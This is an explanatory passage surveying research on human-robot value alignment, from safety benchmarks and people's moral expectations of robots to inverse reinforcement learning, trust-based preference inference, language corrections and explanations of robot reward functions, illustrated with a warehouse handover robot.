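A robot can have rules that everyone agrees with and still break them because it misjudges the scene. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the benchmark. The largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the time picked the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. On short generated videos, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower, Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped less.

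In another part of the test, closer to the warehouse case, the prompt described the limits of a robot's body, such as 10 kg per arm, and the model had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers included an object that broke the stated limit. The prompt stated the rule plainly, but the models had trouble applying it to a picture. The shoulder-height rule requires a similar skill, since the robot has to work out from an image where the worker's shoulders are.

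Five people rated each written scenario and each video, and the researchers discarded items on which the raters disagreed too much. This gives cleaner answers, but the scores cover only cases on which people largely agree. The models date from 2025 and have successors, so the percentages may be out of date. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, came with a further version of the test, ASIMOV-Agentic, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use. *ARC* describes that version as necessary but insufficient, because testing a model does not settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. The point is sound, even though the proposal offers its own scheme to fill that gap.

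An average can also hide whom the errors harm. If a model gets 15% of questions wrong, it matters a great deal whether the mistakes are scattered or fall mostly on, say, disabled people. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Andrew Hundt and colleagues looked for this kind of pattern. Earlier research had shown that an existing robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. That research covered only a few tasks, and they were unlike the ones robots usually do around people.

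The newer tests gave language models decisions that a robot might face, such as how close to come to someone, what facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home. They checked for direct discrimination, meaning different treatment because of who the person is, and separately checked whether the models could tell safe requests from unsafe ones in context. The paper calls for systematic and routine risk assessments before language models run robots. It tested language models, not robots moving among people, so it shows a risk in the decision-making that other safeguards might or might not catch.

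The two lines of research are compatible, since a model can match the majority's view of chainsaws and still treat a worker differently because of her nationality. A list of principles counts as shared by a whole shift only if the robot applies it equally to everyone, and a single agreement rate does not measure that.

### Do people want robots to follow human rules?

So far, "agreement" has meant that the model and the raters give the same verdict on an instruction. But people may judge an act differently when a robot does it. Researchers can test this by describing the same act and changing only who performs it.

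Scheutz and Malle describe a version of the trolley dilemma that Malle and colleagues designed in 2015 to compare how people judge humans and robots. In a trolley dilemma, someone can save several people from a runaway vehicle by doing something that kills one other person. In two online experiments with 316 people in total, participants judged either a human or a robot in that position. None of them met a robot. They had a stronger expectation that the robot would sacrifice the one person, and they blamed it more than the human if it didn't. They generally thought the human was allowed to make the sacrifice, but they blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

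Later research has found that most people readily pass moral judgement on a robot in such a dilemma, and that they justify their verdicts on robots and humans in very similar ways. But differences in how much they blame robots and humans have persisted, and people rate some decisions as better and others as worse when an artificial agent makes them. People seem to apply the same moral concepts to robots as to humans, but do not always expect the same conduct.

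*Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot* reports a study in which participants listened to iCub, a child-sized research robot, present 30 household scenarios. In each, an action violated privacy, freedom or social norms to some degree. Invented examples of such violations would be a robot reading a letter left on the table, locking the biscuit tin or insulting a guest. Participants were most willing to tolerate violations of freedom, then privacy, then social norms. They took longer to answer as the violations became more severe. When the researchers repeated the study with a human in place of the robot, the order of tolerance was the same.

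The study concludes that people tend to put social norms above the other principles. That may be right, but the order depends on the scenarios. If the norm violations were as serious as insulting a guest and the freedom violations as minor as locking the biscuit tin, the order would reflect the severity of the violations more than the importance of the principles. Comparing the robot with the human largely avoids this problem, since any imbalance between the scenarios would affect both.

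The dilemma experiments found different norms for robots and humans, while the household study found the same pattern for both, but they measured different things. The dilemma experiments compared expectations and blame when every option led to a death, whereas the household study compared how people ranked three kinds of everyday violation by how tolerable they were. People could be stricter with a robot about all three and still rank them in the same order. iCub's face and speech may also matter, because they may lead people to apply the standards they use for each other. On this evidence, people seem to rank everyday values similarly for robots and humans but to hold robots to a different standard in at least some hard choices.

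Specialists have also proposed rules that only make sense for robots. The *HRI Value Compass*, from Ghent University and Politecnico di Milano, is an online catalogue of 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Many of the topics, such as respecting privacy and avoiding manipulation, would also suit a human carer, but some are specific to robots. For example, a robot should make its artificial nature clear and not trick people into treating its behaviour as human. One listed benefit is that people can be sincere with a robot because it has no feelings.

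Abbo and colleagues built the catalogue from 43 publications and then revised it with two groups of experts in the ethics of technology. The revision changed the meaning of fairness, for example, from treating everyone equally to treating everyone fairly according to their needs. All the publications came from authors at institutions in North America and Western Europe. The review covered care, education and private homes but left out transport robots, so a warehouse company would need additional guidance. The catalogue also doesn't weight its principles, so an engineer can use it as a reminder to consider both independence and safety, but not to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

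"The same principles" can therefore mean either the principles that people follow themselves or the principles that they want a robot to follow. Suppose the warehouse worker pulls boxes down over her own head several times a day when she is in a hurry, and doesn't mind if a colleague passes her one that way. She may still want the robot never to do it. This double standard can be reasonable, because her colleague can feel the box slipping and the robot may repeat the same bad handover a thousand times. If the company writes her stricter rule into the constitution, she and the robot agree on how the robot should behave, even though she follows a looser rule herself.

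Some questions in the ASIMOV benchmark are about a robot, such as one sorting rubbish while a curious child watches. Others are about a person, such as a 51-year-old man slicing carrots who might forget to use the guard. The overall agreement rate combines both kinds, which is harmless if people apply the same standard to robots and humans. If they don't, a model could learn the standard for humans well and still disappoint the people who work with it.

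For the handover robot, the principles people want it to follow seem a better starting point than the ones they follow themselves, since the worker has to put up with what the robot does. But those principles are harder to observe. An engineer can film workers passing boxes to each other and infer what they care about, but the film shows only how they treat colleagues. To learn how they want a robot to treat them, the engineer has to ask them or let them correct it while it works.

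## How a robot infers its partner's values

A person's choices give a robot some evidence of her values, which is useful because few people could say how many seconds they would give up to spare their back one point of strain. Suppose the warehouse worker can choose each handover by pressing one of two buttons. For an ordinary crate, she picks the slow handover, which takes 9 seconds. Under the handover formula, this is better only if her weight on strain is above 1.5. For a crate from the far end of the shelf, the slow handover would take 14 seconds, and she picks the fast one, which is better only if her weight is below 4. These two choices place her weight between 1.5 and 4. Her choice for a crate whose slow handover takes 11 seconds would then show whether her weight is above or below 2.5.

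This is a small case of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the robot learns behaviour that scores well on it. The inverse problem is to find the reward function that someone's behaviour optimises, given measurements of that behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) attributes this definition, from 2000, to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

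People also press the wrong button. If the worker once picks the fast handover for an ordinary crate, her weight would have to be both above and below 1.5, and no number fits. Roboticists therefore usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\kappa R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\kappa R(a')}}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the score of option $a$ under the person's own weights, and $\kappa$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\kappa = 0$ she chooses at random, and at a very high $\kappa$ she almost always takes the best option. With a weight of 2, the slow handover of an ordinary crate scores one point more than the fast one, so at $\kappa = 1$ she would pick it about 73% of the time. An odd choice now shifts the robot's estimate only a little.

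### A game in which only one player knows the score

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two problems with building an assistant by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. First, a robot that watched people in the morning and adopted their reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Having the robot maximise the person's reward instead easily fixes this. The second problem is harder. The method assumes that people act as if no robot were there, but someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has stood on the hotplate too long.

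Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the interaction between a human and a robot as a two-player game. At every step both receive the same reward, which comes from the human's reward function. Only the human knows that function's parameters, $\theta$. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ (what it assumes before it has observed any choice), and both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. The game doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both score higher if they do.

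An example from the paper shows how a human can do better by teaching a robot than by doing what would be optimal alone. The two make office supplies, with each paperclip worth $\theta$ and each staple worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

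Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is acting for herself concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of her own items by 0.02, to 1.00, but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

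She does best to make one of each unless her preference is strong enough to put $\theta$ below 41/92 (about 0.446) or above 51/92 (about 0.554). Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$ in total, while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. The two are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, and the upper limit follows by symmetry. A person acting alone would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

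Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a simulation, without human participants, in which one program demonstrated a route across a grid and another, the learner, inferred which areas were valuable. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, which revealed little about the other areas. A teaching demonstrator also visited the second-best area. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the learner did better with the teacher on all three measures the study used.

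The best pair of strategies in such a game is hard to compute, but the robot can ignore the full history of the game and keep only its current belief about $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. The original solution also assumes that the players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible with a real person.

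### Teaching, and expecting to be taught

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the programmable human with a model from research on how people teach each other. Their human is noisily rational, but she scores each action by how well the team can expect to do afterwards:

$$P(a_H \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta\, Q(a_H,\, b;\, \theta)}$$

Here $\beta$ is her rationality coefficient, $b$ is the robot's current belief about what she wants, and $Q$ is the team's expected reward if she takes action $a_H$ while the robot believes $b$. Because $Q$ includes the reward from the robot's later actions, an action that corrects a mistaken belief has a high $Q$ even if it achieves nothing else.

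The robot expects her to choose this way and interprets her actions accordingly. It multiplies its belief in each candidate $\theta$ by the probability that a person with that $\theta$ would have done what she just did. This is circular, because her best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on which action is best for her. Fisac and colleagues solve for a pair of strategies, one for her and one for the robot, that are consistent with each other.

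In a simulated kitchen, a human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. She can chop, but only the robot can purée tomatoes. On her second turn she waits. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning learns too little from this and never makes the soup. A robot that expects her to teach it infers that she wants soup, because she would have added the spinach by now if she wanted salad. With four possible recipes and $\beta = 5$, a human who taught and a robot that expected teaching cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under the standard method. When the simulated human acted much more randomly, at $\beta = 1$, the success rates fell to 29% and 24%.

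All of these figures are computed on the assumption that real people follow the model. The human's and robot's strategies can also fit together in more than one way. If the human presses a blue button to ask for a red object and the robot interprets it that way, the code works. But a robot that settled on that code would confuse anyone who expected the blue button to mean a blue object.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether it is being taught. Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may cross the grass, and it sees a person walk along the pavement. If she is just going somewhere, her route is weak evidence that the grass is forbidden, because people often use the pavement even when they may walk on the grass. If she is teaching the robot, her route is strong evidence, because a teacher who wanted to show that the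 grass was allowed would have walked on it. A robot that mistakes an ordinary walk for teaching therefore draws too strong a conclusion, while one that fails to recognise a teacher only learns less than it could.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players receive the same payoff, wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is never better than wrongly assuming that she is not. A robot that takes actions at face value does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is not teaching, because a teacher improves on what she would otherwise have done. With someone who is not teaching, no robot can do better than one that takes her actions at face value.

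They then used demonstrations from 60 online participants, who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. In the teaching half of the experiment, participants were told that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. No participant met or taught a robot. Two algorithms then inferred from each route which colours were safe, one assuming that the person was teaching and the other taking the route at face value. As the proof predicts, assuming teaching when people weren't teaching was a worse mistake than taking a teacher's route at face value. More surprisingly, the algorithm that assumed teaching did no better than the face-value one even on routes from people who were trying to teach. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those people, and the rest moved more like people who weren't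 teaching. This mixture explained only part of the shortfall.

The newest work defends the teaching model on different grounds. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who each have one block left to place on a small tower. One target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. If the robot assumes she is acting alone, it sees this as the only good move for the first shape but one of two equally good moves for the second, so her move can only double the odds of the first shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a 20% probability, the probability rises to one third. The robot still considers the other shape more likely, so it puts its block on top.

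Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If the robot initially gives her shape a probability below one third, nothing she does can stop it from completing the wrong one, however rational it assumes she is. A robot that expects her to teach it has no such ceiling. It can reason that someone who wanted the other shape would have put her block on top, an unambiguous move, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. One move is enough to identify the goal, provided that every goal has its own signal and signalling has no drawback for the person.

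They argue that this makes the robot easier to steer even if its model of the person is inaccurate. That seems right for a person who is trying to steer it, but it helps little with the walker on the pavement, who isn't trying to tell anyone anything. In the warehouse, a worker who is training a new robot is probably teaching, but the same worker an hour before the end of her shift probably isn't. Milli and Dragan's evidence suggests that a robot that can't tell whether she is teaching should assume she isn't.

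### Advice in a dangerous town

The students who played the University of Michigan's search game only accepted or rejected a robot's advice, without teaching or demonstrating anything. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) explain how the robot infers the player's values.

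The player searches 40 sites in a town where gunmen may be hiding. At each site, the advice is either to use an armoured robot, which takes about 15 seconds to deploy, or to go in without it. A player who meets a gunman without the robot loses 5 points of health.

Her reward for a site is

$$R = -w\,h - (1-w)\,c$$

where $h$ is the health lost, $c$ is the cost in time, and $w$ is the weight she gives to health. The two weights add up to 1, so $w$ is a share here and not an exchange rate as in the handover formula. A player with $w = 0.8$ gives health four times the weight of time.

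Trust enters through a simple rule. With probability $t$, her current level of trust (no longer a time in seconds), the player follows the advice without weighing it. Otherwise she decides for herself by the noisy-choice rule, and she may of course arrive at the option that the robot recommended anyway. If $p$ is the chance that she would choose that option on her own, then

$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,p \qquad\qquad P(\text{refuse}) = (1-t)(1-p)$$

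The robot keeps a belief about $w$ and updates it by Bayes' rule. After each decision, it multiplies its belief in every candidate value by the probability of that decision given that value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

As a simplified example, suppose $w$ is either 0.8 or 0.3 and the robot considers both equally likely. At the next site, the expected health loss is 5 without the armoured robot, and deploying it brings a time loss of 4. The player's expected loss is then $5w$ without it and $4(1-w)$ with it. Her rationality coefficient is 1 and her trust is 0.6. The robot still bases its advice on its own weights, and it advises against using the armoured robot.

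| | If $w = 0.8$ | If $w = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the armoured robot | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Expected loss with it | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Chance of going without it if she decides for herself ($p$) | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Chance of accepting the advice | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Chance of refusing it | 0.38 | 0.09 |

If she refuses, the robot's belief in $w = 0.8$ rises by 32 percentage points to $0.384/(0.384 + 0.086)$, or about 0.82. If she accepts, it falls by only 10 points to $0.616/(0.616 + 0.914)$, or about 0.40. If the sites were all alike and her trust stayed the same, it would take four acceptances to cancel out one refusal.

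The difference comes from trust. In this model a player refuses only when she has decided for herself. Both chances of refusal contain the same factor, $1-t = 0.4$, which cancels when the robot compares them. A refusal is therefore equally informative at every level of trust except complete trust, when she never refuses. An acceptance may mean that she agrees with the advice or that she didn't think about it. It would cut the robot's belief in $w = 0.8$ to about 0.05 if her trust were zero, but only to 0.48 if her trust were 0.9.

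The more a person trusts the robot, the less the robot learns from her about what she wants, and if she trusts it completely, it learns nothing. A robot with a trusting partner would have to find out in some other way, perhaps by asking her, or rely on its prior. Bhat and Shi tested one prior that treated all weights as equally likely and another that came from earlier players, who mostly cared more about health. Whether adapting to the player increased her trust depended on which prior the robot started with.

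The clean cancellation also depends on people never refusing advice out of distrust alone. A player who dislikes taking orders from a machine may do the opposite of what it recommends. If the machine recommends speed, it will infer from her refusal that she cares about her health.

### What choices leave open

The worker's two button presses were consistent with any weight from 1.5 to 4. More presses would narrow the range, but no number of similar observations would remove every ambiguity. For example, any behaviour is optimal for someone who cares about nothing, so a reward function of zero fits every record. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that observed behaviour is generally optimal for many reward functions. Algorithms choose among them with extra assumptions, such as a prior.

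One of those assumptions is about how rational people are. In the town example, a player with $w = 0.8$ and a rationality coefficient of 1 behaves, at that site, exactly like a player with $w = 0.62$ and a coefficient of 2. The second cares less about health but acts on her values more consistently. The robot could distinguish the two by comparing sites with different levels of danger, but only if it also estimates each player's rationality. Bhat and colleagues set the coefficient to 1 for their simulated players.

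The noisy-choice rule allows for random slips, which tend to average out, but not for mistakes that always go in the same direction. Suppose the expected loss of 5 comes from an even chance of losing 10 points, and a player with $w = 0.3$ wrongly believes that a gunman is certain to be there. She expects to lose 3.0 without the armoured robot and 2.8 with it, so she leans slightly towards using it. A player with $w = 0.47$ who knew the true odds would behave the same way. If the robot assumes she knows them, it records her error as a preference. Such errors are likely in the Michigan game, because the advising robot has information about the threats that the player lacks.

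Milli and Dragan construct a case in which the model that better predicts people's behaviour leads to worse guesses about what they want. This can happen because details that improve predictions of what people will do can also mislead the robot about why they do it.

Most of these methods also assume that people's values don't change, although they do. In the cooperative game, $\theta$ stays fixed throughout. The Bayesian update in the town search counts the first site as much as the latest. Suppose a player in the example above has accepted ten times in a row, which brings the robot's belief in $w = 0.8$ down to 0.02. She then loses a lot of health and starts to care much more about it, so her true weight becomes 0.8. Because she still trusts the robot at 0.6, she refuses only 38% of the time, and the robot will typically need about a dozen more sites before it considers 0.8 the more likely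 value. Engineers could make the robot discount old evidence, but then a single mistaken choice would count for more.

In the warehouse, it isn't clear what the robot should count as a change of values. A worker who hurries to catch her bus at the end of the day has the same values as she did at noon, but a robot that measures only time and strain would infer every afternoon that she cares less about avoiding strain.

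### Nudges and words

Choosing between two buttons gives the robot little information. If the worker could push the arm down during a handover, the robot would learn both that something was wrong and which way to change its movement. But a push usually changes several things at once. It lowers the crate, brings it closer to her body and slows the handover, and the robot can't tell which of these she wanted.

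*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines physical corrections with speech because a correction alone can be ambiguous. In its main example, a semi-autonomous car is approaching roadworks when the driver nudges the wheel and says, "Stay far from the cones!" The nudge alone could mean that she wants to avoid the cones, change lanes or drive nearer to a puddle. A language model identifies which features of the situation her sentence concerns. In a second query, the model estimates how much the weight on each of those features should change and how confident it is in that estimate.

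The robot then combines the speech and the nudge in a Bayesian update. For features the driver did not mention, it uses a narrow prior around the current weights, so those weights barely change. For the cones, it uses a wide prior, so both the nudge and the sentence can change the weight a lot. A vague remark such as "Stay away!" gets a low confidence score, and the robot relies more on the nudge. In simulated driving and manipulation tasks, the method reduced the error in the learned reward function by over 70% compared with using physical corrections alone or combining the two by simpler rules. In user studies, including one where participants drove a virtual car with a gaming wheel, people found the system easier to understand and more collaborative than the alternatives. The method assumes that the driver's preferences stay the same within each episode.

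*QuickLAP* adjusts the weights on features that the robot already has, but for the robot whose rule measured height from the floor, no weight on that feature would have protected the worker's shorter colleague. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, uses spoken corrections to change the list of features. Suppose a robot carries coffee over someone's desk and she says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds distance from the laptop to the list, broadens it to distance from any electronic device, and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

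Its tests scored the robot's paths from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible). In a simple grid world, an older method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a missing feature was the only problem, but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden a feature it already had. The new method did better overall than methods limited to one kind of edit, both in the grid world and with a simulated robot arm. A further study used people's own wording and demonstrations on a real robot.

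The division of labour between words and demonstrations makes sense. From "Not above my shoulders!" the handover robot would have learned in a second what it could not learn from a month of watching. But using words adds a new source of error, because the language model has to guess how widely the speaker meant her remark to apply. Someone who is worried about her laptop may not care about the desk lamp. The model bases its guess on what it learned in training about people in general, so it will probably be most accurate for people with common preferences.

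These methods also require more of the person than the button presses did. She has to notice that the robot is pursuing the wrong goal and say something that helps correct it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* assumes that she watches the robot's path, compares it with the one she had in mind and describes the difference. A worker who thinks a slow robot is broken, when it is protecting her back, would correct the wrong thing.

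## How people learn a robot's values, and how each side changes the other

A worker who watches the handover robot has the same problem as a robot that watches her. When it lowers an ordinary crate slowly, she can't tell whether the robot gives strain a weight of 2 or 5. She can't predict whether it will hurry with the next crate from the far end of the shelf, so she doesn't know when to put her hands out. She also can't tell whether to correct it, because if her own weight is 2, the robot needs correcting only if its weight is 5.

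Even with better inference, a robot may settle on a reward function that fits a person's choices but that nobody intended. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023) notes that a black-box representation makes such a mistake hard to find. Someone has to check what the robot has learned, and the obvious choice is the person whose values it was supposed to learn.

### Three scouts and a commander

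*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a person and a group of robots could learn about each other during a task. In a browser game, each participant commanded three simulated robot scouts looking for a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way, the scouts could save time, investigate suspected bombs, explore more of the map or collect gold.

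Each participant received one of seven sets of weights for these four goals. The weights in each set added up to 100%, and most sets had one or two dominant goals. The scouts weren't given the weights and started with 25% on each goal. The participant couldn't steer the scouts and saw only the parts of the map they had revealed.

In each round, every scout proposed a route and the participant accepted or rejected it. The scouts then updated their estimate of the weights and moved. They made only one set of proposals per round, so a participant couldn't steer them by rejecting routes until the right one came up. Games averaged about 16 rounds.

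The update assumes a noisily rational participant. For a single proposal, let $f_+$ be the expected results, goal by goal, of plans that include the route, and $f_-$ the results of plans that leave it out. With estimated weights $\theta$ and rationality coefficient $\beta$, the scouts expect acceptance with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta \cdot f_+}}{e^{\beta\,\theta \cdot f_+} + e^{\beta\,\theta \cdot f_-}}$$

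They then shift $\theta$ to make the actual answer more likely. The shift is proportional to $(1-P)(f_+ - f_-)$ after an acceptance and to $-P(f_+ - f_-)$ after a rejection, so an answer they expected changes $\theta$ only a little.

Suppose a detour to a bomb would raise the bomb score by 0.4 and lower the time score by 0.2 (the numbers are invented). With 25% of the weight on each goal and $\beta = 10$, the scouts estimate a 62% chance that the participant will accept. A rejection would move the weights towards time and away from bombs, about 1.6 times as far as an acceptance would move them the other way.

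The scouts also treat the participant as a teacher. They assume that, of the eight possible combinations of answers to three proposals, she tends to pick the one that brings their weights closest to hers. They therefore compare her answer with the alternatives and shift the weights a little further. Milli and Dragan's experiment gives some reason to doubt this assumption, since many people who were trying to teach did not behave as the teaching model predicts. Yuan and colleagues used the same update for every participant, so their results can't show whether the assumption helped.

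### What the explanations added

The scouts always proposed the routes that looked best under their current weights, even when other proposals would have been more informative. Participants could therefore use the proposals to infer those weights. A participant who put a high weight on bombs and saw three routes that avoided them could tell that the scouts had misjudged that weight.

One group of participants saw only the proposed routes. A second group also got a brief reason, such as that a route was in the top 1% for saving time. A third group got a fuller explanation that added the drawbacks, such as less exploration and less gold, and showed how the estimated weights had changed. The software filled sentence templates with content from the scouts' current estimates. After each round, participants rated their satisfaction, and the software used these ratings to choose later templates.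 It also shortened messages that it would otherwise have repeated.

Every two rounds, participants set four sliders to show what they thought the scouts' weights were. The researchers compared rankings of the goals using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.2 means 60% of the pairs of goals are in the right order, and a τ of 0.5 means 75%.

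| | Routes only | Brief reasons | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' estimate compared with the participant's weights (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Point at which the scouts' estimate levelled off | 25% of the game | 25% | 25% |
| Participants' estimate of the scouts' weights | no improvement | levelled off at 75% of the game | levelled off at 50%, most accurate |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

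The scouts ran the same learning program in all three groups, but they learned more in the groups with explanations because participants who could tell what the scouts were pursuing gave more useful answers. This is good evidence that one-way inference is not enough. Participants who saw only routes also never got better at estimating the scouts' weights, even over a whole game.

Full explanations helped participants understand the scouts better than brief ones did, but the scouts did not learn significantly more from those participants. Yuan and colleagues suggest that limiting participants to eight possible answers may have left them little room to use what they knew. A worker who can push the robot's arm or speak to the robot might benefit more from a full explanation. But full explanations also made the game about ten minutes longer, and adding that much time for every crate would be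 impractical in a warehouse.

The sample was 135 students, 45 in each group, after the researchers excluded 19 others for failing attention checks and 13 more because their alignment scores were outliers. Excluding people based on the result being measured can make the differences between groups look clearer than they were. Even in the best group, the scouts' estimates stopped improving with roughly a quarter of the pairs still in the wrong order. Participants could see their weights on the screen, whereas the warehouse worker has never seen hers written down. Explanations did not significantly affect trust, and the researchers think this may be because the scouts always reached their destination.

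### Measuring what people have understood

Sliders are manageable for four goals, but a robot's reward function may have dozens of features. Sanneman's MIT doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), presents measures of how closely a person's reward function matches a machine's. An experiment showed that the match has two components: feature alignment, which is agreement about what matters and how much, and policy alignment, which is agreement about what to do. A worker may correctly believe that the robot ranks a point of strain above a second of time and still be wrong about what it will do with the crate from the far end of the shelf, because that ranking holds whether strain has a weight of 2 or 5, while the robot's choice can depend on the exact weight.

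*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) used one test for each component. In the ranking test, a person ranks the features by importance. Her score is the number of pairwise comparisons that her list shares with the true list, divided by the number that appear in either list. If the robot ranks strain above time and time above battery use, and she swaps the last two, the lists share two of four comparisons, so she scores 0.5.

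In the demonstration test, she shows what she thinks the best behaviour would be:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{hers}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

If the best route earns 10 points, the worst −2 and hers 7, she scores 0.75.

In the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), reward functions with more features were harder to understand and increased people's mental workload. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information raised their workload. Grouping features worked better than the other indirect methods and was associated with lower workload when the function was complex. For example, a robot with separate weights for strain on the back, shoulders and wrists could show the worker a single weight for strain.

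Sanneman and colleagues then used an algorithm to do the grouping. Online participants, who didn't interact with a robot, saw a grid of 25 squares with rewards between −1 and 1, merged into one to eight regions. An explanation's distortion is the average squared difference between each square's reward and the reward shown for its region. If a region worth 0.7 contains squares worth 0.6 and 0.8, for example, each is off by 0.1. Some maps grouped squares by an irrelevant feature, such as their column, so the researchers could vary distortion separately from the amount of detail.

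Fifty-one people did the grid task, and the researchers excluded six of them. When rewards were placed randomly on the grid, greater distortion was correlated with lower scores on the ranking test (−0.83) and the demonstration test (−0.68), and more detail was correlated with more workload (0.53). When rewards changed gradually across the grid, the correlations with distortion were −0.97 for ranking and −0.63 for demonstration, but the correlation between detail and workload was only 0.23 and not statistically significant. In another task, with 47 people and rewards that depended on colours, distortion was less strongly correlated with lower ranking scores (−0.47 and −0.40) and not significantly correlated with demonstration scores. So an explanation can improve someone's idea of what a machine values without helping them work out what it should do.

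Explaining a robot's weights may also not be enough. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two aids with 124 people who watched a program play a strategy game. One aid highlighted what the program was attending to, and the other showed the types of reward it expected. Only the two together significantly improved people's understanding. Someone who works with a robot needs to know what it has detected as well as what it is trying to achieve. If the worker's winter jacket hides her back from the camera, a display of the robot's weights will look normal even as the robot speeds up.

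People also tend to assume that their feedback always improves a machine. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tried to counter this in an online study by showing people a machine's behaviour before and after an update, side by side. Demonstrations that highlighted the contrast helped people judge the update more accurately than demonstrations in the same or random situations. After the worker shouts "Not above my shoulders!", the handover robot could show her how it would now pass a crate to her shorter colleague. That would let her check, before the colleague works with the robot, whether its new rule still measures height from the floor.

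### A robot that acts on a person's state of mind

In the scout game, the participants' weights stayed fixed, and only each side's estimates of the other changed. People who work beside a robot for months may change more than their estimates. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot should model these changes and deliberately influence them.

In their framework, the state of the world has two parts, $s = (e, m)$. The task state $e$ covers things the robot can observe, such as where the crates are. The human state $m$ is hidden and covers such things as trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction. The robot estimates $m$ from cues like posture, facial expression and speech, and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. It also has a model of how each of its actions, including doing nothing, will change $m$. Its reward has two components:

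$$R = \langle\, r_{\text{task}}(e, a),\; r_{\text{sat}}(e, m, a) \,\rangle$$

The first rewards progress on the task and the second rewards the person's satisfaction.

Suppose the worker has started to flinch when the robot's arm approaches. Slowing down would reduce task reward by 3 points and raise satisfaction by 5. The robot slows down if the two count equally, but keeps its speed if satisfaction counts half as much, because the gain is then only 2.5 points. Tsoi and colleagues do not prescribe how to weight the two, so the designer has to choose.

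The paper argues that satisfaction depends on expectations and history as well as results, and that people may prefer a robot that improves to one that gets worse, even if both do the same amount of work overall. This is plausible, but being satisfied is not the same as having one's values met. The paper starts from the idea that people's values change in response to a robot, but its examples of the human state do not include values, and it leaves modeling long-term changes in preferences to future work.

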